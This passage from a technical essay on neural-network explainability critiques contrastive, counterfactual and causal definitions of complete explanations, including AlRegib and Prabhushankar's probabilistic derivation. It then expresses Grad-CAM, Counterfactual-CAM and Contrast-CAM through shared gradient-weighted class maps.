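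An explanation of P's logit alone doesn't give us any of these inequalities. In the earlier example, the logits for bullmastiff, boxer and tiger cat were 3, 2 and 0. If the boxer logit were 5 instead, the network would choose "boxer", although the bullmastiff logit and everything that produced it could be exactly the same. A floppy ear might raise the bullmastiff and boxer logits by 2 each. It would then get a high score in an explanation of the bullmastiff logit but contribute nothing to the choice between the two breeds.

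We can make the problem as bad as we like. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to every logit:

$$S'_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)$$

All the differences between logits stay the same, so the new network gives every image the same probabilities and label as the old one. But if $g$ is a million times the brightness of the top-left pixel, a gradient map for the bullmastiff logit will probably mark little besides that pixel, while a gradient map for $S_P - S_Q$ will not change. So two networks can make the same decisions and have the same answer to every contrastive question, even though the explanations of their logits are very different.

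Explaining P's probability avoids this problem but mixes the contrasts together. From the softmax formula,

$$\nabla \log P_P = \sum_{Q \neq P} P_Q \, \nabla (S_P - S_Q)$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The result is a weighted sum of 999 contrastive gradients, in which likely rivals count for more. With the logits above, the boxer contrast has about seven times the weight of the tiger cat contrast. The sum doesn't tell us the separate terms, just as a household's total spending doesn't tell us what it spent on food.

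To isolate one contrast, we can use a proposal by Christopher Hitchcock that Gijsbers discusses. Hitchcock takes explaining "P rather than Q" to mean explaining P on the assumption that either P or Q is true. For a classifier, the probability of P on that assumption is

$$\frac{P_P}{P_P + P_Q} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(S_Q - S_P)}$$

In the example this is about 0.73 for bullmastiff against boxer, whatever the tiger cat logit is, because the formula involves only the difference between the bullmastiff and boxer logits. Hitchcock's proposal also preserves part of Temple's view, because it still treats a contrastive explanation as an explanation of P but adds an assumption that makes P easier to explain.

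Combining the 999 answers doesn't always give the shortest answer to "Why P?" Suppose that P beats Q if cue A or cue B is present, and P beats R only if cue B is present. With both cues in the input, "cue A" answers the question about Q, and "cue B" answers the question about R. Together they guarantee P, but cue B would do so alone. Conversely, a set of features that guarantees P also guarantees that P beats every rival, but it doesn't show which features matter against which rival.

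Gijsbers reaches a similar conclusion about explanation in general. He argues that the full explanation of a fact consists of all its contrastive explanations, and he equates this with Railton's ideal explanatory text. He doubts that anyone can give a full explanation, or even fully answer a single contrastive question. If a colleague falls past an office window, we can say that he jumped, that he was suicidal, that he distrusted doctors after an operation on the wrong leg, and that no angel caught him, and the list could go on. A single run of a network is more manageable, because the output has a finite number of alternatives and depends only on the input and the weights. But the list of causes becomes open-ended again if someone asks why training produced those weights.

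Contrastive questions about a network can also be ambiguous in a way that affects whether an edit helps to answer them. "Why bullmastiff rather than boxer?" could be only about the order of the two classes, or it could be about what would have produced the label "boxer". An edit might change the logits for bullmastiff, boxer and tiger cat from 3, 2 and 0 to 1, 2 and 4. This edit helps to answer the question about order, because boxer now beats bullmastiff. It fails to answer the question about the label, which is now "tiger cat", because boxer must also beat the other 998 classes.

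### Seeing, doing and imagining

Correlation and counterfactual questions belong to different levels of a hierarchy that Pearl proposed. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, uses it to sort the questions that people ask about AI systems:

| Level | Typical question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How often do people who take the drug recover? | The distribution of the observed data |
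| Doing | How often would people recover if we gave everyone the drug? | The distribution after an intervention |
| Imagining | Would this patient, who took the drug and recovered, have recovered without it? | The result of a different action for the same individual |

Data from one level can leave questions at the next level open. Suppose medical records show that everyone who takes a supplement is healthy, everyone else is ill, and half the population takes it. Perhaps the supplement makes people healthy, or perhaps only healthy people take it. Both models predict the same records. But if we gave the supplement to everyone, the whole population would be healthy under the first model and only half under the second.

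Experiments don't remove every ambiguity either. Suppose that in a large randomized trial, half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated patients. The drug may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. A treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug under the first model, but would have stayed ill under the second. No trial that records only recovery rates can distinguish the two models.

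Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their causal hierarchy theorem that data from one level almost never determine the answers to all questions at a higher level. "Almost never" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero among the possible causal models, as a single point does on a line. Researchers can still often calculate the effect of an intervention from observed data if they add assumptions, such as which variables can influence which.

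### Rerunning a network

Photographs and labels can leave the same kind of gap. If cues A and B always appear together, for example, the AND and OR classifiers assign the same labels, so we can't tell them apart. But anyone who has the classifier can erase cue B from a photograph, run the classifier again and check whether the output is still "yes".

Pearl's method for counterfactual questions has three steps. First we infer the hidden circumstances of the individual case from what happened, then we change the variable in question, and finally we compute the result with everything else unchanged. The first step is where the drug trial fails, because nobody can observe which kind of patient someone is. A deterministic network with fixed weights has no hidden circumstances of this kind. Its output depends only on the input, so if $f$ is the network and $x'$ is the edited image, its output would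 have been

$$f(x')$$

We can compute this by running the network once. The three levels give the same answer for a complete input, since the network's output doesn't depend on whether $x'$ came from a camera or an image editor. If a network uses randomness, for example by switching off random units, we also have to reuse the same random choices.

The levels can still differ for part of an input. Suppose most photographs that show a dog lead also show a dog. The label "dog" will then be common among these photographs, but pasting a lead into a photograph of a kitchen may not change its label.

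Being able to compute every answer also doesn't mean we already have them. If we divide an image into 14 by 14 regions and either keep or black out each one, there are about $10^{59}$ possible edits. The answer to "What if the dog were absent?" covers one of them. If the label changes to Q, that answer might also answer the contrastive question, but if Q is "boxer" and the label changes to "tiger cat", the contrastive question remains open. AlRegib and Prabhushankar's "observed" explanations avoid interventions, so they don't use the main advantage of studying a network instead of a patient, which is that we can easily intervene on it.

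### What if the dog had feathers?

If this question is about pixels, someone has to supply a picture of a feathered dog, and the network's output for that picture is the answer. If it is about the world, we also need to know what the photograph would have looked like, such as whether the dog would have wings and a beak or the same body with feathers instead of fur, and whether its owner would have photographed it beside a cat. We can't reliably determine this from the network's weights.

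*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) separates the problem into three parts. A causal model relates concepts such as feathers and body shape to each other. A mapping turns the concepts, along with other details such as the lighting, into pixels. The classifier turns the pixels into a label. To answer the question about feathers, we would infer the details of the original photograph, change the concept in the causal model, update whatever depends on it, produce the new image and run the classifier. Only the last step uses the network we want to explain, and it is the only step we can carry out exactly.

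The causal hierarchy theorem applies again because a collection of photographs doesn't generally determine the causal model behind them. Bjøru and colleagues measure the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a concept would produce a prediction when both are initially absent. When they know only part of the causal model, they can report a range of probabilities instead of a single value, but the range can be too wide to be informative. In the drug trial, the probability that the drug would have cured an untreated patient who stayed ill ranges from 0, if the drug does nothing, to 1, if it cures some patients and harms others.

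The difference matters in loan decisions. An applicant might receive the counterfactual explanation, "If your education level were higher, your loan would be approved." Karimi objects that such explanations treat features as if people could change each one separately. An extra degree takes years and may raise the applicant's income, reduce their savings or do both. Rerunning the model with only the education entry changed correctly shows how it would decide on the edited form, but that may not be the decision the applicant would get after earning the degree.

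Bjøru and colleagues also point out that pixels cause the network's prediction but rarely cause the attribute it predicts. Painting jowls onto a photograph may change the label to "bullmastiff" without changing the dog's breed. A complete account of the network would therefore answer every question about the label, but not necessarily any question about the dog.

### Karimi's six questions

Karimi argues that explaining AI is a causal problem throughout. He assigns two questions to each of Pearl's levels:

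| Level | Questions |
|---|---|
| Seeing | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate the data? |
| Doing | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? |
| Imagining | Why does it make this decision for this input? Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? |

None of these includes an alternative Q, so his list is narrower in that respect than the three questions of AlRegib and Prabhushankar, though it is broader in others. He calls an answer "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches the prediction of the true structural causal model. This definition covers the distribution of the data, the effects of interventions, and counterfactual outcomes in individual cases.

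His first theorem is that the true model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely, under standard assumptions such as no cycles and no unmeasured common causes. The proof uses the model to calculate each kind of prediction. This result is nearly immediate, because the definition already uses the true model's predictions as the standard of correctness.

The second theorem is that the true model is necessary. If another model differs in even one equation, or in the distribution of its exogenous variables, it must get at least one of the six questions wrong. This follows directly from Karimi's assumption that the six questions are "separating", meaning that any two different models in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of them. The true model's answers are correct by definition, so a model that gives a different answer to a question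 gets that question wrong.

How much we learn therefore depends on whether the assumption is plausible. Karimi defends it for models that predict the same data but differ in the direction of a causal arrow. An intervention on one of the variables can distinguish these models, as in the supplement example. But other models differ only in ways that don't affect their predictions. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a patient recovers, and heads means recovery in one model and tails in the other. The models have different equations but make the same predictions about the data, every intervention and what would have happened to any patient.

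Karimi could reply that the models give different answers to "What underlying factors generate the data?", because his proof takes the answer to include the exogenous variables and the equations. That would preserve the assumption by making the whole model part of one answer, but then it would be unsurprising that only the true model can answer all the questions. He could instead count models as the same whenever they agree on all six answers. This would make the assumption true, but it would reduce the theorem to the claim that a correct set of answers requires a model that gives those answers.

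Karimi's argument for necessity also shifts between claims about the network and claims about the world. He warns that a hidden factor might influence both a model's inputs and its outputs, or that the output might cause the input. These are serious concerns about how a photograph relates to a dog's breed, but they don't apply to the label a deterministic network computes, which depends only on its input and weights. Elsewhere he distinguishes the causal model of the network from that of the world, and describes research into a network's internal mechanisms as a successful case of exact causal discovery. For questions about the network alone, the true causal model is already available as the long list of operations and parameters, which nobody can absorb. He accepts that even a perfect causal model of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts people understand.

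Karimi anticipates the complaint that his theorems are tautologies. He calls them a "normative ideal" and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor that the data allow. Researchers rarely have access to that classifier, but it gives them a definite limit to approach. He says practical explanation methods likewise approximate causal discovery. He concedes that he has exchanged one hard problem for another, and that heat maps and other correlation-based explanations may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies.

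The reply successfully defends the definition, since it is useful to say what a correct answer would be even if nobody can reach it. The comparison with the Bayes optimum is less convincing as an account of progress. We can measure how far a classifier falls short of that optimum by its extra errors, but Karimi's definition requires answers to match the true model exactly. He lists approximate causal models as a subject for future research. Until someone specifies how large an error is acceptable, and on which questions, an explanation that gets one counterfactual slightly wrong fails his standard, and so does one that gets everything wrong.

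## The probabilistic definition of a complete explanation

Karimi's standard requires a causal model, whereas the older standard of AlRegib and Prabhushankar uses conditional probabilities and makes no claim about causes. They motivate the three questions with an account of reasoning, then use a short derivation to argue that answering all three makes an explanation complete.

### Explanations as hypotheses

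AlRegib and Prabhushankar begin with three ways of reasoning. Deduction applies known rules to known features, and they think it plays a small part in neural networks, which have to learn both. An ordinary network uses induction. Training stores general knowledge in its parameters, and the network relates each new image to that knowledge to predict a class with some probability. In abduction, we reach a conclusion by forming explanations, which are hypotheses that would support it.

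A network can classify a spoonbill inductively by detecting a pink, round body and a straight beak. It could also hypothesize that the bird can't be a flamingo, because its neck isn't S-shaped, and conclude that it is a spoonbill. On this account, "Why P?", "What if?" and "Why P rather than Q?" are three ways to generate such hypotheses. *Stochastic Surprisal* (2023) takes the same view and traces it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who saw abduction as reasoning from effect to cause. The view is attractive in practice because explanations could help to make decisions as well as justify them afterwards.

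Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2021), in *Contrastive Reasoning in Neural Networks*, tested this by giving a small second network contrastive features as well as the usual ones. AlRegib and Prabhushankar report that this made recognition 4% more robust on CIFAR-10C, a set of deliberately corrupted images, and raised accuracy by 5.2% on Office, where the test images come from a different source than the training images. They regard these gains as heuristic support for the idea that the kinds of explanation are complementary. The gains are reasonable evidence that contrastive features contain useful information, but they aren't evidence about counterfactual features. *Introspective Learning* (2022) also argues that the questions together allow abductive reasoning, but uses only contrastive questions.

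AlRegib and Prabhushankar define abduction more loosely than usual, counting any hypothesis that supports the prediction. For example, "Its neck isn't S-shaped" counts for "spoonbill" even though it supports "fox" equally well. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) uses the more common definition, inference to the most plausible explanation, which requires comparing hypotheses and choosing one. Neither definition limits hypotheses to three kinds, so the claim that three are enough depends on the derivation.

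### Features and "observed" explanations

The derivation needs a set of features, $T$, which contains everything the network has learned to base decisions on:

$$T = \{T_1, T_2, \dots, T_M\}$$

The lecture slides *Basics of Visual Explainability* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2023) list beak, neck, legs, feathers, water, grass and teeth as example features. The features that lead to class P, $T_p$, are a union of some of these, and those that lead to class Q are $T_q$. Features may overlap.

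A real network has no such list. AlRegib and Prabhushankar acknowledge that networks do not keep their features separate and suggest thinking of $T$ as the span of the network's parameters, or as a curved surface in a very high-dimensional space. In another lecture, *Causality and Visual Explainability*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) concede that no defined set of pixels counts as a feature across images. So $T_p$ is easy to write down for a cartoon spoonbill, but nobody can write it down for VGG-16, and the definitions include no method for calculating a probability that depends on it.

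An "observed" explanation takes the network's decision as given and does not change the image. AlRegib and Prabhushankar still allow two restricted "interventions". We can condition on a different class, for example by asking about flamingo features in a photograph of a spoonbill, or combine the learned features differently. They describe the change of class as $\Pr(T \mid do(Y))$, borrowing Pearl's notation for setting a variable to a chosen value. The notation fits poorly because the image determines the label in a classifier. Overwriting the label would not change the image's features, so $\Pr(T \mid do(Y))$ would equal $\Pr(T)$.

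### The two definitions

Definition II.1 says that an explanatory map is any function that maximizes

$$\Pr\left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{K} T_i \;\middle|\; Y\right)$$

where $Y$ is any class the network can output, $K$ is between 1 and $M$, and the union contains all the required features that specifically lead to $Y$. In words, the map looks for features that are probable given the class.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar assign a term of this form to each question when they introduce it, and assign terms again in the derivation. The two sets don't fully match:

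| Question | Term when introduced | Term in the derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Why P? | $\Pr(T_p \mid P)$ | $\Pr(T_p \mid P)$ |
| What if? | Probability of an altered feature set, given the original class | $\Pr(T_p^c \mid P)$ and $\Pr(T_q^c \mid Q)$ |
| Why P rather than Q? | $\Pr(T_{p,q} \mid Q)$, where $T_{p,q}$ is the intersection of $T_p$ and $T_q$ | $\Pr(T_q \mid Q)$ |

The superscript $c$ stands for "complement", so $T_p^c$ covers whatever $T_p$ leaves out.

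Definition III.1 then says that a complete explanation is the union of such maps over all $N$ classes:

$$M_c = \bigcup_{j=1}^{N} M_j, \quad \text{where } M_j \text{ maximizes } \Pr\left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{K} T_i \;\middle|\; Y_j\right)$$

The definition doesn't mention the three questions, so the derivation has to connect it to them. For an ImageNet classifier, a thousand maps answering "Why bullmastiff?", "Why boxer?" and so on would seem to satisfy the definition's literal wording without answering any what-if questions.

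### The derivation line by line

AlRegib and Prabhushankar take a classifier with only two classes, P and Q, and one image. The probabilities of the two classes add up to 1:

$$1 = \Pr(P) + \Pr(Q)$$

The law of total probability lets us split each class into the cases where its features are present and the cases where they are not:

$$1 = \Pr(P \mid T_p)\Pr(T_p) + \Pr(P \mid T_p^c)\Pr(T_p^c) + \Pr(Q \mid T_q)\Pr(T_q) + \Pr(Q \mid T_q^c)\Pr(T_q^c)$$

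Bayes' theorem reverses a conditional probability:

$$\Pr(P \mid T_p) = \frac{\Pr(T_p \mid P)\Pr(P)}{\Pr(T_p)}$$

If we substitute this into the equation above and do the same for the other three terms, the probabilities of the features cancel:

$$1 = \Pr(T_p \mid P)\Pr(P) + \Pr(T_q \mid Q)\Pr(Q) + \Pr(T_p^c \mid P)\Pr(P) + \Pr(T_q^c \mid Q)\Pr(Q)$$

AlRegib and Prabhushankar now interpret the terms. A map that maximizes $\Pr(T_p \mid P)$ is a correlation explanation, and one that maximizes $\Pr(T_q \mid Q)$ is a contrastive explanation. They compare $T_p^c$ to the question "What if the bullmastiff were not in the image?", so any map that maximizes a term with a complement is a counterfactual explanation. They add the three:

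$$M_c(x) = M_{cu}(x) + M_{ct}(x) + M_{cf}(x)$$

Here $M_{cu}$ is the correlation map, $M_{ct}$ the contrastive map and $M_{cf}$ the counterfactual map. The paper concludes that a complete explanation answers all three questions. It then restates this, "in other words", as the claim that a technique that answers all three questions is complete. That is the converse, and it needs its own argument, because a technique could answer these three questions and still be unable to answer others.

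### Putting numbers in

The algebra is correct up to the interpretation, as long as $T_p^c$ means that $T_p$ is absent and none of the features has probability 0 or 1. But it would hold for any such feature $T_p$, even "someone took the photograph on a Tuesday", so we can't use it to determine which features explain the decision.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar don't give a numerical example, so we chose the numbers below. Let $\Pr(P)$ be 0.8, $\Pr(Q)$ be 0.2 and $\Pr(T_q \mid Q)$ be 0.6.

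| $\Pr(T_p \mid P)$ | P, with $T_p$ | P, without $T_p$ | Q, with $T_q$ | Q, without $T_q$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1 |

The total is the same whether the features are chosen well or badly. The two terms for P always add up to 0.8, so increasing one decreases the other. A single choice of $T_p$ therefore can't maximize both the correlation term and the counterfactual term, although AlRegib and Prabhushankar say that the sum of the three maps "maximizes all probabilities".

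We could select features separately for each map, using those always present given P for the correlation map and those never present given P for the counterfactual map. If we do the same for Q, the four terms reach 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. They add up to 2, so they are no longer parts of the original equation.

$T_p^c$ could instead be the set of features that the network didn't use to decide P, as AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe it in words. In the photograph of the dog and the cat, the dog's face would then belong to $T_p$ and the cat to $T_p^c$. But the photograph contains both, so they aren't mutually exclusive. If each had a probability of 0.9 given P, the two terms for P would be 0.72 each and already add up to 1.44. The law of total probability requires $T_p^c$ to mean that $T_p$ is absent, but in the examples it has to mean features that are present and unused.

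It is also unclear what varies. $\Pr(P)$ is the probability the network gives to one image. If the image is fixed, so are its features, and $T_p$ is either present or absent. When it is present, $T_p^c$ has probability zero, so we can't condition on it, and the equation simplifies back to $1 = \Pr(P) + \Pr(Q)$. The terms make better sense as frequencies across many images, but then they would describe how the network treats a class in general, rather than the one decision the question was about.

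### Features given the class, or the class given the features

Definition II.1 itself is also ambiguous, because the union could mean that at least one of the features is present or that all of them are. If it means at least one, adding a feature can never lower the probability, so taking all $M$ features is always a best choice, and the explanation of every decision would be "everything the network has learned". If it means all of them, adding a feature can never raise the probability, so a single very common feature is always a best choice, and "it has feathers" would probably be enough for any bird.

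The condition that the features be required and lead specifically to $Y$ is presumably meant to rule this out. But then this condition selects the features, and the maximization adds nothing. The logical accounts instead define an explanation as the smallest set of features that meets a stated condition.

The direction of the conditional probability makes this worse. Suppose a network correctly classifies equal numbers of spoonbills and flamingos. All of them are pink, and 90% of the spoonbill photographs show a neck that is clearly not S-shaped. The probability of a pink body given "spoonbill" is 1, and the probability of the distinctive neck is 0.9. The pink body therefore ranks higher under Definition II.1, even though pinkness leaves the probability of "spoonbill" at one half and the neck raises it to 1.

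AlRegib and Prabhushankar themselves describe training as maximizing $\Pr(P \mid T_p)$, the probability of the class given the features. Current formal definitions use that direction. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, a set of features $S$ is sufficient for the decision on input $x$ if

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\left(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right) \geq \delta$$

We draw other inputs $z$ from a stated distribution $D$, keep only those that match $x$ on the features in $S$, and check that the network makes the same decision as it does for $x$ with probability at least $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.95$, the neck passes this test and the pink body fails.

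The reversal is also a problem for the counterfactual term. The question "What if the bullmastiff were not in the image?" is about what the network would decide without certain features. The second line of the derivation comes close to answering this with $\Pr(P \mid T_p^c)$, the probability of P when those features are absent. Applying Bayes' theorem replaces that term with the probability that the features are absent given P, which can't be used in its place.

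For example, suppose that in two networks $\Pr(P)$ is 0.8 and $\Pr(T_p \mid P)$ is 0.9, so that P occurs without $T_p$ in 8% of cases. In the first network, $T_p$ is absent in 25% of all cases, so the probability of P given that absence is 0.08/0.25, or 0.32. In the second, $T_p$ is absent in only 10% of cases, so the probability is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. When $T_p$ is absent, the first network mostly switches to Q and the second mostly keeps P, but all four terms in the final line can be identical for the two networks.

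Even $\Pr(P \mid T_p^c)$ would describe images that happen to lack the features, which belongs to Pearl's level of seeing, and may differ from the result of erasing those features from this image. The complement also covers only the absence of features. AlRegib and Prabhushankar count "What if the dog had feathers?" as a counterfactual question too, and in their toy example they change a spoonbill's legs, neck or body. Only changing the legs or the neck makes the bird a flamingo, but no term in the derivation distinguishes these changes.

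### The contrastive term

$\Pr(T_q \mid Q)$ doesn't involve P, only the features that go with Q, which are what we ask about with "Why Q?". If the network had chosen Q, it would have been the correlation term. Miller's definition, as McAreavey and Liu restate it, instead pairs the fact with the foil. An earlier paper by Prabhushankar and colleagues also used both classes, defining contrast as the difference between the representation that classifies an image as P and the one that classifies it as Q.

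A few pages before the derivation, AlRegib and Prabhushankar used a different term, based on the features that P and Q share. The *Basics of Visual Explainability* lecture uses a third, based on features that lead to P "but not to" Q, and then repeats the derivation with its original terms. The three versions select different features of a spoonbill. Suppose that a spoonbill's features are a pink body, a straight beak and a neck that isn't S-shaped, and a flamingo's are a pink body and an S-shaped neck.

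| Version | Features selected for "Why spoonbill rather than flamingo?" |
|---|---|
| Shared features (2022, when introduced) | Pink body |
| Features of Q (2022 and 2023, in the derivation) | Pink body, S-shaped neck |
| Features of P but not Q (2023 lecture) | Straight beak, neck that isn't S-shaped |

Only the 2023 version gives a sensible answer. The intersection selects what the two birds have in common. Even if "neck" counts as one feature that both classes use, whatever its shape, the intersection would also include "body", so it would not explain why the ornithologist's map highlights the neck. If the derivation used the 2023 version, its term would be the probability, given P, of the features that version selects. This term does not appear in the four-part sum.

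### Adding maps and adding classes

The second-to-last line of the derivation adds probabilities, but the last line adds heat maps. A probability is one number and a heat map is a grid of scores, so we can't infer how to combine heat maps from the fact that some probabilities add up to 1. Definition III.1 uses a union of maps, which might just mean keeping all of them.

Adding the scores would lose information. In the bullmastiff example, the correlation map highlights the dog, the counterfactual map highlights the cat and the contrastive map highlights parts of both. If we give each animal a score of 1 whenever a map highlights it, both animals total 2, and we can't tell which one supported the decision. The plus signs more plausibly mean "together with", in which case a complete explanation is a set of separate maps, each labelled with the question it answers.

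AlRegib and Prabhushankar offer some visual evidence for the equation. They trained a network to recognize four kinds of structure in seismic images from the Netherlands, then produced correlation, counterfactual and contrastive maps for an image that it labelled "fault", a break in the rock. The counterfactual map highlighted the horizons, another of the four classes, and the contrastive map traced the fault more closely than the correlation map did. They say the equation is visually validated because the three maps together highlight features across the whole image. But this coverage doesn't show that the maps are accurate, since a single map that highlighted every pixel would also cover the image.

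The derivation also covers two classes, while the definition covers $N$. The algebra extends easily:

$$1 = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[\Pr(T_j \mid Y_j)\Pr(Y_j) + \Pr(T_j^c \mid Y_j)\Pr(Y_j)\right]$$

Here $T_j$ is the set of all features of class $Y_j$. With 1,000 classes, this sum has 2,000 terms. One belongs to "Why P?", 999 belong to questions such as "Why boxer?", and the other 1,000 concern absent features. The general version would therefore need far more than three maps. The two-class case also hides the difference between "not P" and "Q".

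### A more charitable reading

We can drop the maximization and the sum of maps and keep the simpler idea that each class's features are either present or absent, and that these two cases cover all of its probability. An explanation that deals with both cases for every class leaves out no part of the network's output. Read this way, the derivation is a checklist. An ordinary heat map for "bullmastiff" shows features that went with the decision, and with the checklist we also ask about the features that played no part in it and about the other classes.

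The later lecture supports this reading. According to its slides, complete explanations describe all learned features, whether or not they are present in the image. In the slightly different version in the closing summary, they describe all the features in an image, including those not involved in the decision. Neither version mentions the three questions.

The checklist is useful, but covering all the probability doesn't give us the answers, as the AND and OR classifiers show. Suppose that half of all inputs contain both cues and half contain neither. Let $T_p$ be "both cues are present" for the class "yes", and $T_q$ be "both cues are absent" for the class "no". On these inputs, both classifiers output "yes" when $T_p$ holds and "no" when $T_q$ holds, so the terms are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 for both.

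Someone who knew all four terms exactly would still not know what happens if we remove cue B alone, which changes only the AND classifier's answer. For the same reason, they couldn't properly answer "Why yes rather than no?" The derivation therefore doesn't support the claim that an explanation that accounts for all the probabilities answers the three questions. We can still adopt the questions as a reasonable standard because people want to ask them.

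### Later versions

The authors' later work keeps the three questions but changes much of the argument around them. Their 2023 lecture on causality repeats the definition of an explanation as features made probable by the class, but concludes that explanations "do not highlight causal features". Prabhushankar, AlRegib and Wang (2025), in *Inferential Machine Learning*, present the three questions as ways to extract knowledge already stored in a trained network. They argue that we can extract information about flamingos from the network given only a photograph of a spoonbill. This claim is more modest than completeness and doesn't require the probabilities to sum to a particular value.

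Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, return to the split between the features that an explanation selects and those that it leaves out. They start from a standard decomposition of variance, which measures how much the network's output $y$ varies:

$$V[y] = V[E(y \mid S_x)] + E[V(y \mid S_x)]$$

$S_x$ is the image with everything hidden except what the heat map selects. Prabhushankar and AlRegib argue that researchers who test a heat map by running the network on the masked image consider only $V[E(y \mid S_x)]$. They attribute the rest of the variance to the features the heat map left out.

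This definition is a better starting point than the 2022 derivation because it concerns how the output depends on the features, which we can test by running the network on a masked image. Trying every combination of the remaining features would take too long, so they estimate the rest from contrastive maps. They compute one map for each class whose probability exceeds a threshold and measure how much the maps vary from pixel to pixel. Unselected features, which the 2022 derivation assigned to counterfactual questions, now belong to contrastive ones.

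For the bullmastiff, the new uncertainty map highlighted the areas around the region that Grad-CAM marks, especially the snout, which other breeds share. When the researchers added enough noise for VGG-16 to label the photograph "coral reef", both maps became more scattered and overlapped more. They take the overlap as a sign that the explanation is less trustworthy, since the region credited with the decision is also uncertain. The uncertainty map therefore helps us judge how far to trust the Grad-CAM map, but it doesn't show what the network would decide if the snout were missing.

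## Deriving the three heat maps from one set of gradients

AlRegib and Prabhushankar say that three existing methods together give a complete explanation in practice. Grad-CAM answers "Why P?", Counterfactual-CAM answers "What if?" and Contrast-CAM answers "Why P, rather than Q?" All three use the activations in a network's last convolutional layer and a gradient taken at that layer, and they differ only in which gradient they use. We can therefore write all three maps in terms of one set of class maps and check how much of each question they answer.

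### Grad-CAM

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that shows where its pattern appears. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its filters often detect parts of objects and its feature maps still record where those parts are.

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and let $Z$ be the number of cells in the grid. To explain class $c$, Grad-CAM backpropagates the logit $S_c$ to this layer and averages the gradients over the grid, which gives each feature map one weight:

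$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps:

$$H_c = \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k$$

We call $H_c$ the signed map for class $c$. A cell with a positive score contains patterns that tend to raise the class's logit, and a cell with a negative score contains patterns that tend to lower it. Grad-CAM displays only the positive part, which we write as $[H_c]^+$, and stretches it to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative scores because those cells probably belong to other objects in the image. The maps located objects less accurately when the negative scores were kept.

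For some networks, the signed map accounts for the logit exactly. ResNet-18 computes the logit by averaging each feature map over the grid, taking a weighted sum of the averages and adding a constant. The scores in $H_c$ therefore add up to the logit minus that constant, and setting a region's activations to zero lowers the logit by exactly the region's total score. VGG-16, the network in the dog-and-cat example, instead passes its last feature maps through several more layers. For such networks, the weights are only what Selvaraju and colleagues call a "partial linearization" of those layers.

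Averaging the gradients can also put scores in the wrong place. Suppose a feature map has two cells, each with an activation of 1, and the logit's gradient is 2 at the left cell and 0 at the right. The average gradient is 1, so both cells get a score of 1, although small changes to the right cell have no effect on the logit. *Attri-Net* (2024) notes, citing work by Draelos and Carin, that Grad-CAM may highlight regions the model did not use.

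### Negating the gradients

Counterfactual-CAM negates every gradient before averaging. This turns the signed map into $-H_P$, so the heat map shows $[-H_P]^+$, the regions that lower P's logit.

Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced this variant, interpreted it as marking things whose removal would make the network more confident in P. AlRegib and Prabhushankar interpret it as marking what the network would have used for its decision if the object it did use were missing. In the photograph of the dog and the cat, one interpretation is about removing the cat and the other is about removing the dog.

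The algebra supports the original reading, at least for small changes. If the cat's patterns lower the bullmastiff logit, weakening them should raise it. But we can't infer that the network would rely on the cat if the dog were removed, because that depends on the logits of the other classes, and $H_P$ contains no information about them.

Before any rescaling, subtracting the counterfactual map from the correlation (Grad-CAM) map gives the signed map $H_P$, so the two maps together contain only the information in $H_P$.

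### The loss behind Contrast-CAM

Contrast-CAM follows the same steps as Grad-CAM but backpropagates a loss, $J(P, Q)$, instead of a logit. Prabhushankar and colleagues use cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. For a target class $c$, cross-entropy is $-\log P_c$, where $P_c$ is the probability the network gives to that class.

They describe $J$ as a loss "between P and Q" without saying which is the target. It must be Q, because if the target were P, the loss would not depend on Q, and all 999 contrastive maps for a photograph would be identical. They also say that setting Q equal to P gives the ordinary training loss for P, which fits this interpretation.

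The descriptions differ on where to take the gradient. The 2020 paper defines contrast as a gradient with respect to the network's parameters, but backpropagates the loss to the last convolutional layer to get one grid of gradients per feature map. AlRegib and Prabhushankar's 2022 formula uses the gradient with respect to that layer's weights. In their 2023 lecture, Prabhushankar and AlRegib backpropagate the loss to the last convolutional layer within Grad-CAM.

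We will take the gradient with respect to the activations. A layer's weights include a small filter for each pair of input and output channels, so averaging their gradients over space would not give one number per feature map. The 2022 formula also cuts off negative values, a step that isn't in the 2020 description. We will keep the cut-off so that all three maps follow the same rule.

### One formula for all three maps

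The derivation in this part and the numerical examples after it are our own. With Q as the target, the loss is

$$J = -\log P_Q = -S_Q + \log \sum_j \exp S_j$$

and its gradient with respect to an activation $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial A} = \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial A} - \frac{\partial S_Q}{\partial A}$$

Averaging the gradients and weighting the feature maps are both linear steps, so the same relation holds between the maps. This gives all three heat maps in terms of the signed maps:

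| Question | Heat map |
|---|---|
| Why P? | $[H_P]^+$ |
| What if P's evidence were absent? | $[-H_P]^+$ |
| Why P rather than Q? | $\left[\sum_j P_j H_j - H_Q\right]^+$ |

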